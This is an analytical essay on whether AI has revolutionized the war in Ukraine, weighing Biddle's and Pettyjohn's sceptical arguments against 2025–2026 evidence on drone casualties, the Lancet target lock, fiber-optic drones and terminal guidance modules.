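# The claim that the Ukraine war shows AI has not revolutionized warfare

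## Who makes the claim, and the artillery evidence behind it

Since 2023, a number of military analysts, most of them American, have argued that artificial intelligence changed the war in Ukraine only marginally. The strongest form of the argument is that the war would have gone much the same way without any AI. On this view, Russia and Ukraine have fought with trenches, minefields and millions of unguided shells, much as armies did in 1917 and 1943. They also used enormous numbers of drones, but people flew them. Whether a drone reached its target depended on radio jamming, on how many more drones the factories could supply, and, from 2024, on fiber-optic cable, which could not be jammed.

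People who make this claim can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence. Some mean that drones have not revolutionized war. Others mean that AI has not revolutionized drones, whatever effect drones have had on war. The most cautious mean only that AI has not revolutionized warfare yet, a claim that one successful year for autonomous weapons could make outdated. The best-known numbers in the debate are from 2023 and bear on the claim about drones, but have little to do with software.

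### Drones, jamming and what counts as a revolution

Most of the argument concerns the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small, cheap aircraft with an explosive charge, which a pilot steers into the target while watching live video from its camera. A radio-controlled one can cost as little as $350, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia*. It sends video and receives commands over a radio link. Electronic warfare, or jamming, overwhelms that link, or the satellite signals the drone navigates by, with noise. A fiber-optic drone avoids this by trailing a thin cable back to its pilot. Greenwood's *What Military Revolution?* cites a finding by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, that 60–80% of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets in 2024.

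Autonomy means that software takes over some of the work of navigating, finding a target, choosing it and striking it. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) describes machine vision as software that lets a drone store the image of a target and stay locked on as the target moves. When such software steers only the last stretch, toward a target a human has already picked, it is usually called terminal guidance. A drone that searches an area and selects its own targets has far more autonomy. In a swarm, many drones coordinate with one another without waiting for their operators.

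"Revolution in military affairs" is also a term of art. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defense minister from 2019 to 2020, traces it to Soviet theorists of the 1970s and 1980s, who expected networked precision weapons to give whoever had them first an overwhelming advantage. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment then widened the idea to include doctrine and organization, and the 1991 Gulf War became the standard example. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Zagorodnyuk (2026) counts a change as a revolution only if new technology produces new ways of operating and forces lasting changes in how armies organize themselves, until those that keep to the old methods can no longer compete. Greenwood, a retired Marine colonel, uses the same three ingredients and notes that the strategist Andrew Krepinevich counted only ten such revolutions since the fourteenth century. A definition by Vickers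 and Martinage, quoted in Military Strategy Magazine, is slightly easier to meet because it requires only that the older means of war become obsolete or subordinate. Artillery in Ukraine is clearly not obsolete, but whether it has become subordinate is open to debate.

### Biddle's calculation

Stephen Biddle, a professor at Columbia University, made the sceptical case in August 2023 in *Back in the Trenches*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, and in a short version for the defense news site C4ISRNET. He listed AI alongside drones, satellites, hypersonic missiles and networked communications, and asked whether together they had made the battlefield more lethal than in earlier great wars.

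His main sum concerns artillery. Ukraine's defense ministry put Russian casualties in the first year of the invasion at 146,820. Biddle assumed that artillery caused 85% of them, and he took from the Brookings Institution an estimate that Ukraine fired about 1.65 million rounds in that year:

146,820 × 0.85 ÷ 1,650,000 ≈ 0.076

That is between seven and eight casualties per hundred rounds, which Biddle gives as about eight. He reasoned that if drone spotters and digital targeting had transformed artillery, the figure should be far higher than in the world wars. He made the same kind of comparison for tanks.

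| Biddle's comparison | World War I | World War II | Ukraine, first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties per 100 artillery rounds | about 2 | about 3 | about 8 (Russian casualties) |
| Tanks lost, as a share of those on hand at the start | Britain: 98% in four days at Amiens, 1918 | Germany: 113% in 1943, 122% in 1944; Soviet Union: 109% and 80% | Russia: 50–96%; Ukraine: at least 51% |

The range for Russian tank losses is wide because the open-source group Oryx had photographs of 1,688, while Ukraine's defense ministry claimed 3,253. Russia had about 3,400 tanks in service at the invasion. Even the higher figure gives a loss rate below Germany's in 1943, when few people thought the tank was obsolete.

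The tank comparison is stronger than the artillery one, in which every input is uncertain. The casualty count comes from one of the belligerents, though if the ministry exaggerated, the true rate is lower and Biddle's case is stronger. The 85% is the midpoint of an 80–90% range that observers had suggested for *Ukrainian* casualties, and Biddle applied it to Russian ones. This has a limited effect, since a share of 60% would still give more than five casualties per hundred rounds. The trend line is harder to defend. Biddle describes a steady, almost linear rise of 0.05 casualties per hundred rounds per year since 1914, but he bases it on three points, with none between 1945 and 2022. Decades of no change followed by a sudden jump would fit those points too. The rise from three to eight casualties per hundred rounds is also an increase of more than two and a half times, which seems small only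 if one already accepts the trend line.

Biddle also based his argument on how much territory changed hands. Russia took more than 42,000 square miles in under a month in 2022, and Ukraine retook 2,300 around Kharkiv that September, but Russia needed ten months to take the city of Bakhmut. Both armies had much the same equipment throughout. Biddle concluded that skill, the depth of the defenses and the reserves behind them explain the results better than technology does.

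All three comparisons rest on a theory about adaptation. Armies under lethal fire spread out, dig in, hide and shoot back to suppress the enemy. By Biddle's figures, one volley from an artillery battalion can wipe out a company of 100 soldiers massed in the open on a 200-yard front. The same company, spread over a 1,000-yard front and 200 yards deep, might lose fewer than ten, and with some concealment and a poorly centered volley, perhaps five. Dispersion also leaves targets too small to justify expensive munitions. A guided 155-millimeter shell costs about $100,000, too much to spend on two men in a foxhole even when a drone has found them. In CFR's October 2023 webinar *Military Strategy in the Contemporary World*, Biddle also warned that people post videos of successful drone attacks but not of failures, which makes drones look far deadlier to the public than they were in soldiers' hands.

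### Casualties move from shells to drones

Biddle's 85% was a reasonable guess in 2023 but is badly wrong for 2026. One brigade commander, quoted on the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, estimated that artillery caused 90% of casualties in the summer of 2023 and that drones had since come to cause 80%. The Kyiv Independent gave the same 80% for the whole battlefield in the spring of 2026. Zagorodnyuk wrote in April 2026 that drone units make up 20% of Ukraine's force and inflict over 80% of enemy casualties. *Russian Blood and Treasure*, a July 2026 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, mentions estimates above 90% for Russian losses. In September 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reported a figure of 95% from the former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov, but it refers to strikes, not casualties.

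Nearly all of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and officers, and the numbers do not fit together perfectly. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) gives the defense ministry's count of 302,000 Russian casualties from drones between January and 25 October, each with a video that a government agency checked. The count for April is 33,961. Fedorov, then still minister, put the total number of Russians killed or seriously wounded that month at 35,203. Together, these figures would attribute 96% of April's casualties to drones and leave almost none for artillery, mines and glide bombs, so the ministry was probably not counting quite the same thing both times. Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, on ChinaTalk, agreed that it is a mistake to quote the 80% figure without context. Still, no plausible correction would bring artillery's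 share of casualties back to 85%.

Casualties per shell is therefore no longer a useful measure of how lethal this battlefield is. The foxhole argument holds up even less well. Dispersion protected soldiers partly because a precise weapon cost too much to use on two of them, but a $350 drone is cheap enough to send after one. CSIS describes Russian infantry entering a "kill zone" 20–40 kilometers deep, perhaps half a dozen men at a time, trying to slip between Ukrainian positions. These men are about as dispersed as infantry can be, yet drones find and hit many of them as they cross.

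This evidence undermines the numbers more than the theory of adaptation. Russian units move in tiny groups to avoid the catastrophic losses of a massed assault, as Biddle would expect, but they advance more slowly as a result. CSIS estimates that the main offensives of early 2026 advanced 50 to 90 meters a day, compared with 3,000 to more than 7,000 in the opening phases of 2022. Drones are one reason, but CSIS also lists dense minefields, layered fortifications and heavy shelling, and Biddle had always said that deep, prepared defenses produce stalemate whatever the attacker brings. A RUSI analyst interviewed in 2026 for *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* likewise gave drones some credit for Ukraine's improved position, but gave more to better coordination of drones, infantry and artillery.

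A crude version of Biddle's calculation gives roughly eight casualties per hundred drones, about what he found for shells. At the ministry's rate, drones would cause about 370,000 Russian casualties in a full year. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, Ukrainian companies built 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, compared with about 5,000 drones a year in 2022. The estimate mixes two years, leaves out other types of drone and ignores all the drones used against vehicles, so it is good to an order of magnitude at most. But it suggests that the individual drone is not exceptionally effective; the change is that an army can afford many more of these precise weapons.

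### Pettyjohn's "Evolution Not Revolution"

Biddle wrote about technology in general. Six months later, Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, looked at drones specifically in *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024). She accepted that they had transformed the battlefield by making it hard to mass troops or surprise the enemy, but judged the change to be evolutionary.

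Pettyjohn's reasons were mostly about the limits of the drones used in 2022 and 2023. Human pilots flew nearly all of them, and needed a lot of training to hit the weak points of a moving vehicle. The drones shared little data with one another. Because they were small, they more often disabled a tank than destroyed it, and artillery or aircraft finished the job, though a skilled or lucky pilot might destroy one. Pettyjohn found drones working in "stacks", not the swarms that newspapers described. In a stack, several drones with different tasks work together because their operators talk to each other or use shared software. Both armies said they were using AI to improve aim, but she thought its actual use was probably limited.

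Neither side kept an advantage for long. Most of the technology was commercial, so the other side could buy it too. Ukraine pioneered attacks with FPV drones, and Russia was using them against the Ukrainian counteroffensive by the summer of 2023.

Parts of this are now out of date. Pettyjohn ranked surveillance and targeting above drone strikes. She also wrote that small drones cannot substitute for howitzers, in a March 2024 summary for War on the Rocks, *Drones Are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine but in an Evolutionary Fashion*. Drones still do not match the weight of fire of an artillery barrage, but they now do most of what artillery used to do to infantry. Her point about human pilots has held up much longer.

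She also qualified her argument on this point. She wrote that drones may reshape doctrine and organization and "truly revolutionize warfare" as they become more autonomous and connect more widely with other weapons. Their lack of autonomy and networking is a large part of her case against a revolution, so her verdict should change if they gain both. She was making the "not yet" claim, although people often cite her for the stronger one.

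### The sceptics of 2025 and 2026

Layton Mandle, a postdoctoral fellow at the US Army War College, took a harder line in *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems*, dated 8 May 2025. Mandle (2025) gave three reasons why drones are not revolutionary: they had not affected strategic outcomes, countermeasures were reducing their effect, and they still depended on human control. He cited reports that FPV drones accounted for only 10–15% of destroyed vehicles and usually hit vehicles that mines or missiles had already stopped. He also argued that millions of drones could not make up for a shortage of soldiers, and that Russia's larger army could outlast Ukraine's.

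Events in the following year weakened most of these reasons. CSIS estimates that Russia lost 30,000 to 34,000 men a month in 2026 while recruiting about 27,000, and that it gave up a net 400 square kilometers in April and May. The ratio of Russian to Ukrainian casualties, between 2:1 and 3:1 for much of the war, probably rose to nearly 8:1 in the first half of 2026, in large part because of drones. Ukraine has not won the war, but these figures are hard to reconcile with the view that drones cannot offset a numerical advantage. Human control is the reason that held up best, but it came with an exception. Mandle thought that fully autonomous swarms *would* be revolutionary, because no human-controlled defense could react fast enough.

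On 2 June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group that tracks the fighting daily, made the narrower claim that neither army had used AI drones at scale and that talk of an immediate AI drone revolution was "premature". Both armies had meanwhile turned to fiber-optic drones, which were simpler. The claim applies only to AI drones, and it is the most precise of that year's sceptical judgments and the easiest to check later.

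Antonio Salinas, a US Army officer, and Jason LeVay, who teaches at the Army's staff college, have, unusually, argued both sides. In May 2025 they wrote in War on the Rocks that FPV drones had brought armies close to a radical change in how wars are fought. Nine months later Salinas and LeVay (2026), in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, withdrew that claim. They compare drones to medieval cavalry. In the account of history they follow, knights dominated because the Roman state that had trained disciplined infantry was gone, and the stirrup had little to do with it. They argue that drones are effective in Ukraine because Russia could neither maneuver on the ground nor control the air. In their view, an army that could do both would overrun the drone operators and their launch sites, and drones would still be deadly but not decisive. Another War on the Rocks contributor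 likewise called Ukraine's drones substitutes for missing capabilities.

This explanation fits the casualty figures of 2026, while Biddle's artillery calculation does not. But the war in Ukraine can hardly test it, because the competent, maneuvering army with full air cover is hypothetical. Salinas and LeVay acknowledge that no two large forces have yet fought each other while maneuvering with drones in the air. They also concede that Western analysts, including themselves, may have been too quick to judge Russia by a standard of maneuver that no longer fits. They say almost nothing about AI.

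### A drone revolution without an AI one

Zagorodnyuk's article of April 2026 is the most developed reply to the sceptics. He agrees that armies still need armor and artillery but considers this irrelevant, because earlier revolutions did not abolish older weapons either. To those who see drones as a poor country's air force, he answers that Iran used large numbers of cheap one-way attack drones against US forces and their allies in the Middle East and exposed the limits of some of the best air defenses in the world. This weakens the view that only badly run armies suffer from drones. It is a weaker reply to Salinas and LeVay on ground combat, since those drones were hitting bases and infrastructure.

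His case rests on what he calls "affordable precise mass". In the revolution of the 1990s, a few expensive guided weapons did the work of many unguided ones, so Western armies shrank their forces and stockpiles. Ukraine has shown that an army can have both precision and quantity. He derives most of the other changes he describes from this. For example, air superiority at high altitude no longer protects troops from what flies at a hundred meters, and large formations draw fire before they can assemble. Units now repair, modify and even build their own weapons, and he counts this as the organizational change that a revolution requires.

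Very little of this needs AI. Zagorodnyuk calls the role of autonomy "growing, but still uneven" and says fully autonomous weapons are immature and often perform below expectations in battle. As of April 2026, pilots and their teams still supplied most of the intelligence in drone warfare. He expects autonomy to multiply the effect of the other changes once it matures, but he thinks they have already reshaped war without it. So he rejects what Biddle and Mandle say about drones but agrees, for now, with what the Institute for the Study of War said about AI.

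CSIS broke with that position three months later, in a July 2026 study. The study describes a major increase in the use of AI in Ukraine's strikes behind Russian lines, one that "is changing the character of warfare". Its leading example is the Hornet, a $6,000 attack drone whose software picks out targets in its video.

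## The AI target lock of 2023–24 and the simpler methods that overtook it

Like the Hornet, earlier drones in this war were said to have software that finds its own targets. In autumn 2023, journalists reported that Russia had such a weapon in a version of the Lancet-3 and that Ukraine had one in the Saker Scout. By the following February, neither had made a visible difference at the front, and the episode became the sceptics' best evidence.

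The Lancet is a loitering munition, a one-way attack drone that can search an area before it strikes. It entered the war in summer 2022 and mainly attacks artillery, radars, antennas and supply vehicles. Ukrainska Pravda's *A scalpel against air defences* (2026) reports that it works with a reconnaissance drone that relays the control signal, which let the early version strike up to 40 kilometers behind the front.

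### What a target lock does

A target lock starts when a person marks a vehicle in the drone's video. The software stores the appearance of that patch of the image and searches for it in every new frame. It measures how far the patch has drifted from where it should be and corrects the drone's course until impact. This is only terminal guidance, whereas Pettyjohn observed that the Saker Scout, if it did what its promoters said, could find a target and decide to attack it without any human involvement.

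Even the modest version would have mattered a great deal, because a drone that has locked on needs no more commands and so can't be stopped by jamming its control link. According to Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn’t*, published in February 2024, armies could also have replaced scarce, skilled pilots with conscripts who only had to point and click, and one person could have supervised many drones instead of watching a single video feed until impact.

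### The missing box

From autumn 2023, Russian videos of Lancet operators' screens often showed the notice "target locked" and a box that followed the target. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage of an attack in late January 2024 in which a Lancet locked onto an armored vehicle, then turned aside at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. Software that follows a pattern of light and dark can easily make such a mistake, since it may have no way to tell a vehicle from anything else with a similar outline.

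On 14 February David Hambling, a freelance journalist writing for *Forbes*, reported that the box and the notice had been missing from about two weeks of new videos. He concluded that Russia had released the software too early and then withdrawn it. Breaking Defense asked three specialists about his conclusion. Pettyjohn and Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian drones at the think tank CNA, thought it probable. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, said it "looks about right" but doubted that independent confirmation could exist.

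They differed more about the future. Bendett thought both armies were going slowly to get the technology right and would scale it up once they had. Pettyjohn doubted it would scale at all in this war, because of the cost. Kott warned against demanding too much of the technology, since an army fighting for survival would gladly take a system that helped only some of the time.

Hambling's inference was reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. A viewer cannot tell from a video whether the software is steering the drone or only drawing a box to help the operator. A missing box does not prove that the software is off either, because the maker could have changed the display. The videos are also a poor sample, since the side that fired the weapon chooses which ones to publish. Forbes' *Spiking The Guns* (2024) reports that one Ukrainian officer told RUSI researchers he had seen his gun "destroyed"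 online several times while it still worked.

The same problem affects the evidence in the Lancet's favor. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), a US Army War College article, repeats a Russian claim that 77.7% of Lancets hit their targets up to mid-2024. If that rate is based on published strikes rather than launches, it leaves out most of the drones that jamming, nets or gunfire stopped.

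### The Lancet's guidance since then

The disappearance of the box, which the sceptics cite, lasted about a month. On 1 March 2024, SOFX's *Russia’s Lancet Drone May Have Autonomous Targeting Capabilities* (2024) reported that in new videos the screen showed the type of vehicle, such as a Leopard 2 tank or a Gvozdika self-propelled gun, where the generic notice used to be. Naming a vehicle takes object recognition, which is harder than following a patch of an image. The manufacturer, ZALA, had apparently replaced its software rather than abandoned it. According to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate*, Hambling himself wrote around the start of 2025 that the lock-on problems "now seem to have been solved" and that operators used the feature in about a third of attacks.

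Software that chooses targets has progressed much more slowly. In March 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence agency published a list of 62 electronic components from the Lancet and a smaller relative, the Scalpel. An operator still guides both drones in real time, according to ArmyInform's *Ukraine’s Military Intelligence Releases Detailed Information on Russian Loitering Munitions* (2026), though Russia was trying to add elements of autonomous targeting to the Lancet with Nvidia computing modules. Ruzic instead treats the Lancet as a success for military AI and writes that Russian target-selection algorithms run without meaningful human review. The Ukrainian agency is more reliable on this point because it worked from the hardware. Ruzic is more persuasive about ZALA's Z-16E, the reconnaissance drone that accompanies the Lancet. It now detects, identifies and tracks targets automatically,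 so AI may help to find a target that a human then attacks.

Claims that a weapon acted autonomously are still hard to check. On 16 March 2026, debris from a Lancet landed beside the Independence Monument in Kyiv, far beyond the drone's usual range. According to the Kyiv Post, the outlet Defense Express reported that the drone had used AI to fly in a swarm and strike without an operator. Sereda's *How the wreckage of the ‘Lancet’ ended up on Maidan* reports a simpler explanation from Serhiy Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defense minister. He said the Russians had taken the warheads out of 40 Lancets, added batteries and waited for a favorable wind, so that wreckage would turn up in the capital.

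Better software has not made the Lancet more prominent. According to Ruzic, open-source trackers counted roughly 2,800 strikes through mid-2024, and Ukrainska Pravda put the Russian count at around 4,000 in April 2026. If the two counts are comparable, the pace fell from more than 110 strikes a month to fewer than 60. ZALA had given the drone a thermal camera, heavier warheads and a range of up to 100 kilometers with relay drones. But Ukraine had begun to shoot Lancets down with small interceptor drones, which better aim does not prevent.

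### Jamming, and why armies bought more drones instead

Jamming's success depends on how strong the noise is compared with the pilot's signal at the drone's receiver, and distance favors the defender. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so a drone 5 kilometers from its pilot and 100 meters from an equally powerful jammer receives the noise 2,500 times more strongly than the commands. Hills or trees also block the drone's line of sight to the pilot as it descends to attack. The link is therefore most likely to fail in the final seconds, when the pilot most needs it.

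The cheapest response to jamming was to change frequency. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army Research Centre, draws on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers. In 2023 most FPV drones used two bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they were spread between about 300 and 1,200 megahertz, and neither army had enough jammers to cover that whole range along the front. Anyone with a portable receiver tuned to the right channel could watch the video from older analog links. Digital links that hop between frequencies made this harder for the enemy to do.

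The other response was to accept the losses. Pettyjohn told Breaking Defense that neither side was investing in better protection against jamming because it would make the drones too expensive to buy in the numbers needed. Both preferred to buy many and count on some getting through. On price alone, this makes sense. If 60–80% of drones fail to reach their targets, as RUSI found for Ukraine in 2024, an army has to launch between two and a half and five for each one that arrives. At $350 apiece, each arrival costs between $875 and $1,750. An anti-jamming radio or guidance computer that added $350 per drone would have to double the share that arrive just to break even. This calculation leaves out the crew time that each failed drone also wastes.

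Production grew accordingly. The Ukrainian figures below are from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* and cover all military drones. The Russian figures cover only FPV drones and come from the Ukrainian military. Romanenko's *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs* (2026) reports the plan for 2026, as given by Ukraine's commander-in-chief. The 2025 figure follows from a General Staff statement in RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year* (2026) that the 2026 plan was 3 million higher than the year before.

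| Year | Ukraine, all military drones | Russia, FPV drones |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 800,000 | no figure |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | no figure |
| 2025 | at least 4 million | about 4 million |
| 2026 (planned) | 7 million | 7.3 million |

How many drones Ukraine uses is less certain. Molloy writes that its forces went from using about 10,000 a month in 2024 to an average of more than 200,000 a month in 2025. The first number is hard to reconcile with an output of 2.2 million drones in 2024, unless it refers to the start of the year or to a single type. The second is plausible, and it means Ukraine used more drones on an average day in 2025 than the total number of Lancet strikes Russian trackers have counted in the whole war.

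### The cable

On 7 March 2024, three weeks after Hambling's article, Beskrestnov reported that Russia was controlling FPV drones over a thin fiber-optic cable. Armies have had wire-guided missiles for decades. A Ukrainian manufacturer whose company built a fiber-optic drone in 2022 told Molloy that the obstacle was the spool, which cost $1,000 for 500 meters of cable. Cheap Chinese fiber had since made such drones affordable.

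The drone carries the spool, so the cable unwinds behind it and lies where it falls. Commands and video travel through the cable as pulses of light. Because the drone sends out no radio signal, the radio detectors that soldiers use to spot approaching drones do not pick it up. The video stays sharp until impact, even inside a building or basement, where a radio-controlled drone would lose contact. Crews also land these drones beside roads and leave them there to watch for passing vehicles.

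The cable has drawbacks. Bendett told CEPA, a Washington think tank, that the spool makes a drone larger, heavier and slower, and therefore easier to shoot down. These drones typically have 10-inch propellers, compared with 7-inch ones on radio-controlled drones. Soldiers also complained that they take a long time to prepare. In the woods of the Kursk region, pilots had to fly slowly to keep the cable from catching on trees, and Ukrainian soldiers shot drones down with shotguns. The enemy can also follow a cable back to the crew, as happened to at least one Russian drone base. According to CEPA and Molloy, range was about 10 kilometers in early 2025 and usually 15 to 25 by January 2026. Ranges of 40 to 65 kilometers have been reported since then.

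Fiber solved only one of the two problems the target lock was meant to solve. A fiber-optic drone, like a radio drone, needs a pilot from launch to impact, and pilots are still scarce. In May 2026 Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone operator, told the Kyiv Independent that Russia's drive to recruit students for its drone forces had reached only 16% of its target in four months.

### Kursk

Fiber-optic drones had their first large test after Ukraine invaded Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. Ukraine's troops there depended on a single supply route, from Sumy to Sudzha, and Russian crews used the drones to watch and attack it. Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, found that a disproportionate share of the fiber-optic strikes in Russian videos up to September 2025 took place in this small sector. Ukraine lost 25% more vehicles in Kursk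 than Russia did, a ratio that Sutea calls unprecedented. Many of Ukraine's losses were supply trucks and personnel carriers, along with Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles. A Ukrainian medic recalled that logistics "just collapsed". Ukraine withdrew in March 2025.

The 25% figure compares vehicle losses from all causes, so it does not measure what fiber-optic drones destroyed. In Kursk, Russia also used guided bombs, many radio drones and infantry assaults with heavy casualties, with North Korean troops among the attackers, and an army supplied by one road is vulnerable to any weapon that can reach that road. The videos have the same bias as the Lancet videos. Still, the soldiers' accounts support their main point, that vehicle-mounted jammers no longer protected anyone on that road. There is no comparable testimony for the target lock.

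### The verdict of 2025

The Institute for the Study of War's sceptical report of June 2025 also explained why both armies had turned to fiber instead of machine vision. The head of a Ukrainian drone company blamed weak guidance algorithms and the position of Russia's jammers. Many jammers stood along the front line rather than beside the targets, so drones lost contact soon after launch, when a target lock is useless because the camera has nothing to lock onto. Another Ukrainian developer, who had tested machine vision for almost two years, called it "raw". He said it generally worked on fixed-wing drones flying longer distances, but FPV cameras could not recognize a target from 500 meters away and the software had trouble following moving targets. A fiber-optic drone avoids both problems because its link holds from launch and a person identifies the target.

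The institute recorded an exception, in which Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 drones a day that flew in groups of two to six, selected their own targets and struck without an operator's approval. That is far more autonomy than any Lancet has demonstrated. But even 50 a day is about 1,500 a month, less than half a percent of the FPV drones Russia was building, and the institute regarded these flights as tests.

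Western technology had no better record. In *America's Drone Delusion* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at RUSI, wrote that many products marketed as "transformational", citing vaguely described use in Ukraine, had proved ineffective there or failed outright. He singled out Western start-ups' drones, which could not cope with constant jamming and harsh conditions. Bronk mainly warns against preparing for a war with China by buying AI-enabled drones, and he accepts that small drones have fundamentally changed infantry combat. His criticism was fair for the period it covers, but within six months the Hornet, also from a Western start-up, had become a conspicuous exception.

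### When the cable became expensive

Fiber's great advantage was that it was simple and cheap, but its price rose sharply in 2026. A 50-kilometer spool that used to cost about $300 now costs about $2,500, the Kyiv Independent reported in May. Other fiber prices make the increase credible. Ordinary telecommunications fiber in China rose only from $2.33 to $5.80 a kilometer between early 2025 and January 2026, according to The Moscow Times (2026). But by March, suppliers in Western markets were asking $33 to $35 a kilometer for a grade that tolerates tight bends, according to DroneXL (2026). At $35 a kilometer, 50 kilometers of fiber costs $1,750, excluding winding, packing and shipping.

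Demand explains much of this. The *Kyiv Post* estimates that Russia and Ukraine used 50 to 60 million kilometers of fiber in 2025. At 20 kilometers per spool, that would be enough for two and a half to three million drones, perhaps a third of all the FPV drones the two countries built. Nikolaev (2026), in *Стало известно, что осложнит выпуск дронов на Украине*, relayed a *Financial Times* report in November that drone makers' demand could reach 146 million kilometers by the end of 2026. New AI data centers compete for the same supply. Ukraine has no optical fiber industry, and its drones destroyed Russia's only plant in the spring of 2025, according to 404 Media. Both countries now depend on China for fiber.

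Before the increase, a $350 drone with a $300 spool cost $650, less than the $875 to $1,750 that an army had to spend for each radio drone that arrived. With a $2,500 spool, the fiber-optic drone costs at least $2,850, so it would be more expensive even if it never missed. Short cables are still affordable, and so are long ones against a target such as a howitzer. But the Kyiv Independent reported that Russian units now find it harder to use fiber-optic drones in large numbers. Ukraine is less affected because it relies on them less. It can also use Starlink, the satellite internet service, to which Russian forces have lost nearly all access. A terminal now costs less than a long coil of fiber, according to Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones*.

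Responsible Statecraft's *Fiber-optic drones show profound limits of 'cutting-edge' weapons* argues that cables suit only a front that barely moves, because an army advancing quickly over long distances would get them tangled in its wheels. The article presents fiber as proof that remotely controlled weapons are inherently fragile. That is a good argument against drones that need a constant link, but it also supports giving them enough autonomy to finish an attack without one. The small computers that Ukrainian developers use for machine vision cost about $100, the price of two kilometers of cable in 2026.

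## Guidance modules that take over when the pilot's link fails

A terminal guidance module lets a drone finish its attack after its connection to the pilot fails, whereas a fiber-optic cable keeps the pilot connected until impact. The module is a small computer, usually with its own camera, that fits on the front of an ordinary FPV drone. It is the most common form of AI on the small drones that now cause most of the casualties, so the claim that AI has mattered only marginally depends a good deal on how well the module works.

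### What the pilot does and what the software does

A soldier still launches the drone, flies it to the right area and searches the video for something to attack. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from early 2025 by Kateryna Bondar, describes a demonstration in which the pilot found a moving truck and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck and the computer took control, using a neural network to keep correcting the truck's outline as it moved. With some modules, a pilot who still has a link can nudge the drone toward a weak spot in a tank's armor, but the drone flies on alone if the link fails.

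This works against jamming if the pilot locks on early enough. CSIS reports that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach only 200 to 300 meters, so a pilot who locks on from 500 meters has finished his part before the drone comes within their range. Larger jammers disrupt much wider areas. Some modules have a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction through those areas until the signal returns, but the pilot can't pick a target until it does.

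Humans therefore still find the target, identify it and decide to attack. Ukraine's stated policy is that a human must make every decision to strike, according to the Reuters report *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025).

The best-known module is the TFL-1, made by The Fourth Law, a Kyiv company that Yaroslav Azhnyuk founded in 2023. On a drone certified in July 2026, the operator can designate a target from up to a kilometer away, even a vehicle moving at 80 kilometers an hour, according to DroneXL (2026). Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent in October 2025 (*AI drones in Ukraine*) that his software can still recognize a vehicle that passes through shadow or behind trees, where software that locks onto a patch of pixels would fail. The newspaper compared the pilot's part to the focus tracking on a good camera and wrote that last-mile targeting was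 "not exactly a technological revolution".

### Prices and spread

Reported prices for the TFL-1 differ by a factor of three. CSIS gave $50 to $100, and the Kyiv Independent gave roughly $70. Resilience Media reported a price of about $50 on the online marketplace of Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defense technology accelerator. The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) put the cheapest version at $150 in August 2026. The company sells software licenses as well as hardware, so these prices may not all cover the same thing.

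Such modules were rare in 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of that year's output by CSIS's count. In November 2025 Pavlov and Hunder reported that Ukraine had dozens of guidance systems, some installed in thousands of drones. DroneXL, citing the trade outlet The Defender, reported that by July 2026 factories were producing tens of thousands of drones a month with The Fourth Law's modules. Ukraine planned to build about 580,000 military drones of all types a month in 2026, so the company's modules were probably in 3% to 15% of new drones.

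Other companies also make these modules, but it is unclear how many. Azhnyuk predicted in September 2025 that most frontline drones would have similar systems within six to nine months, according to the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor. The following summer, his own company's output was well short of the number needed to equip most frontline drones.

### How often guided drones hit

The most quoted figure also comes from Azhnyuk, who told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade using his products had raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 20% to 80%. The newspaper called the results preliminary. It did not name the brigade, give the number of flights or say whether the same pilots had attacked similar targets before and after.

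In July 2025, Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* (2025) repeated the company's promise of two to five times as many successful missions for 10–20% more money. By September the company was promising two to four times as many. The brigade's rise from 20% to 80% is a fourfold increase, at the top of the September range, so even by the company's account the brigade did unusually well.

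CSIS reports a rise in success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Bondar took these numbers from interviews with people from several Ukrainian military organizations and companies, who agreed on them. The estimate is not based on a trial, and some of those interviewed had a commercial reason to make it. The study sums up the gain as three to four times, although its ranges imply 3.5 to 8 times. For drones flown by hand, it also gives rates of 10–15% for most missions and 30–50% for highly skilled pilots. A guided drone does only 1.4 to 2.7 times better than a highly skilled pilot, so much of the benefit would then come from bringing weak pilots up to the level of good ones. The Ukrainian drone commander known as "Magyar", who does not make modules, expected the same in early 2025, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech*.

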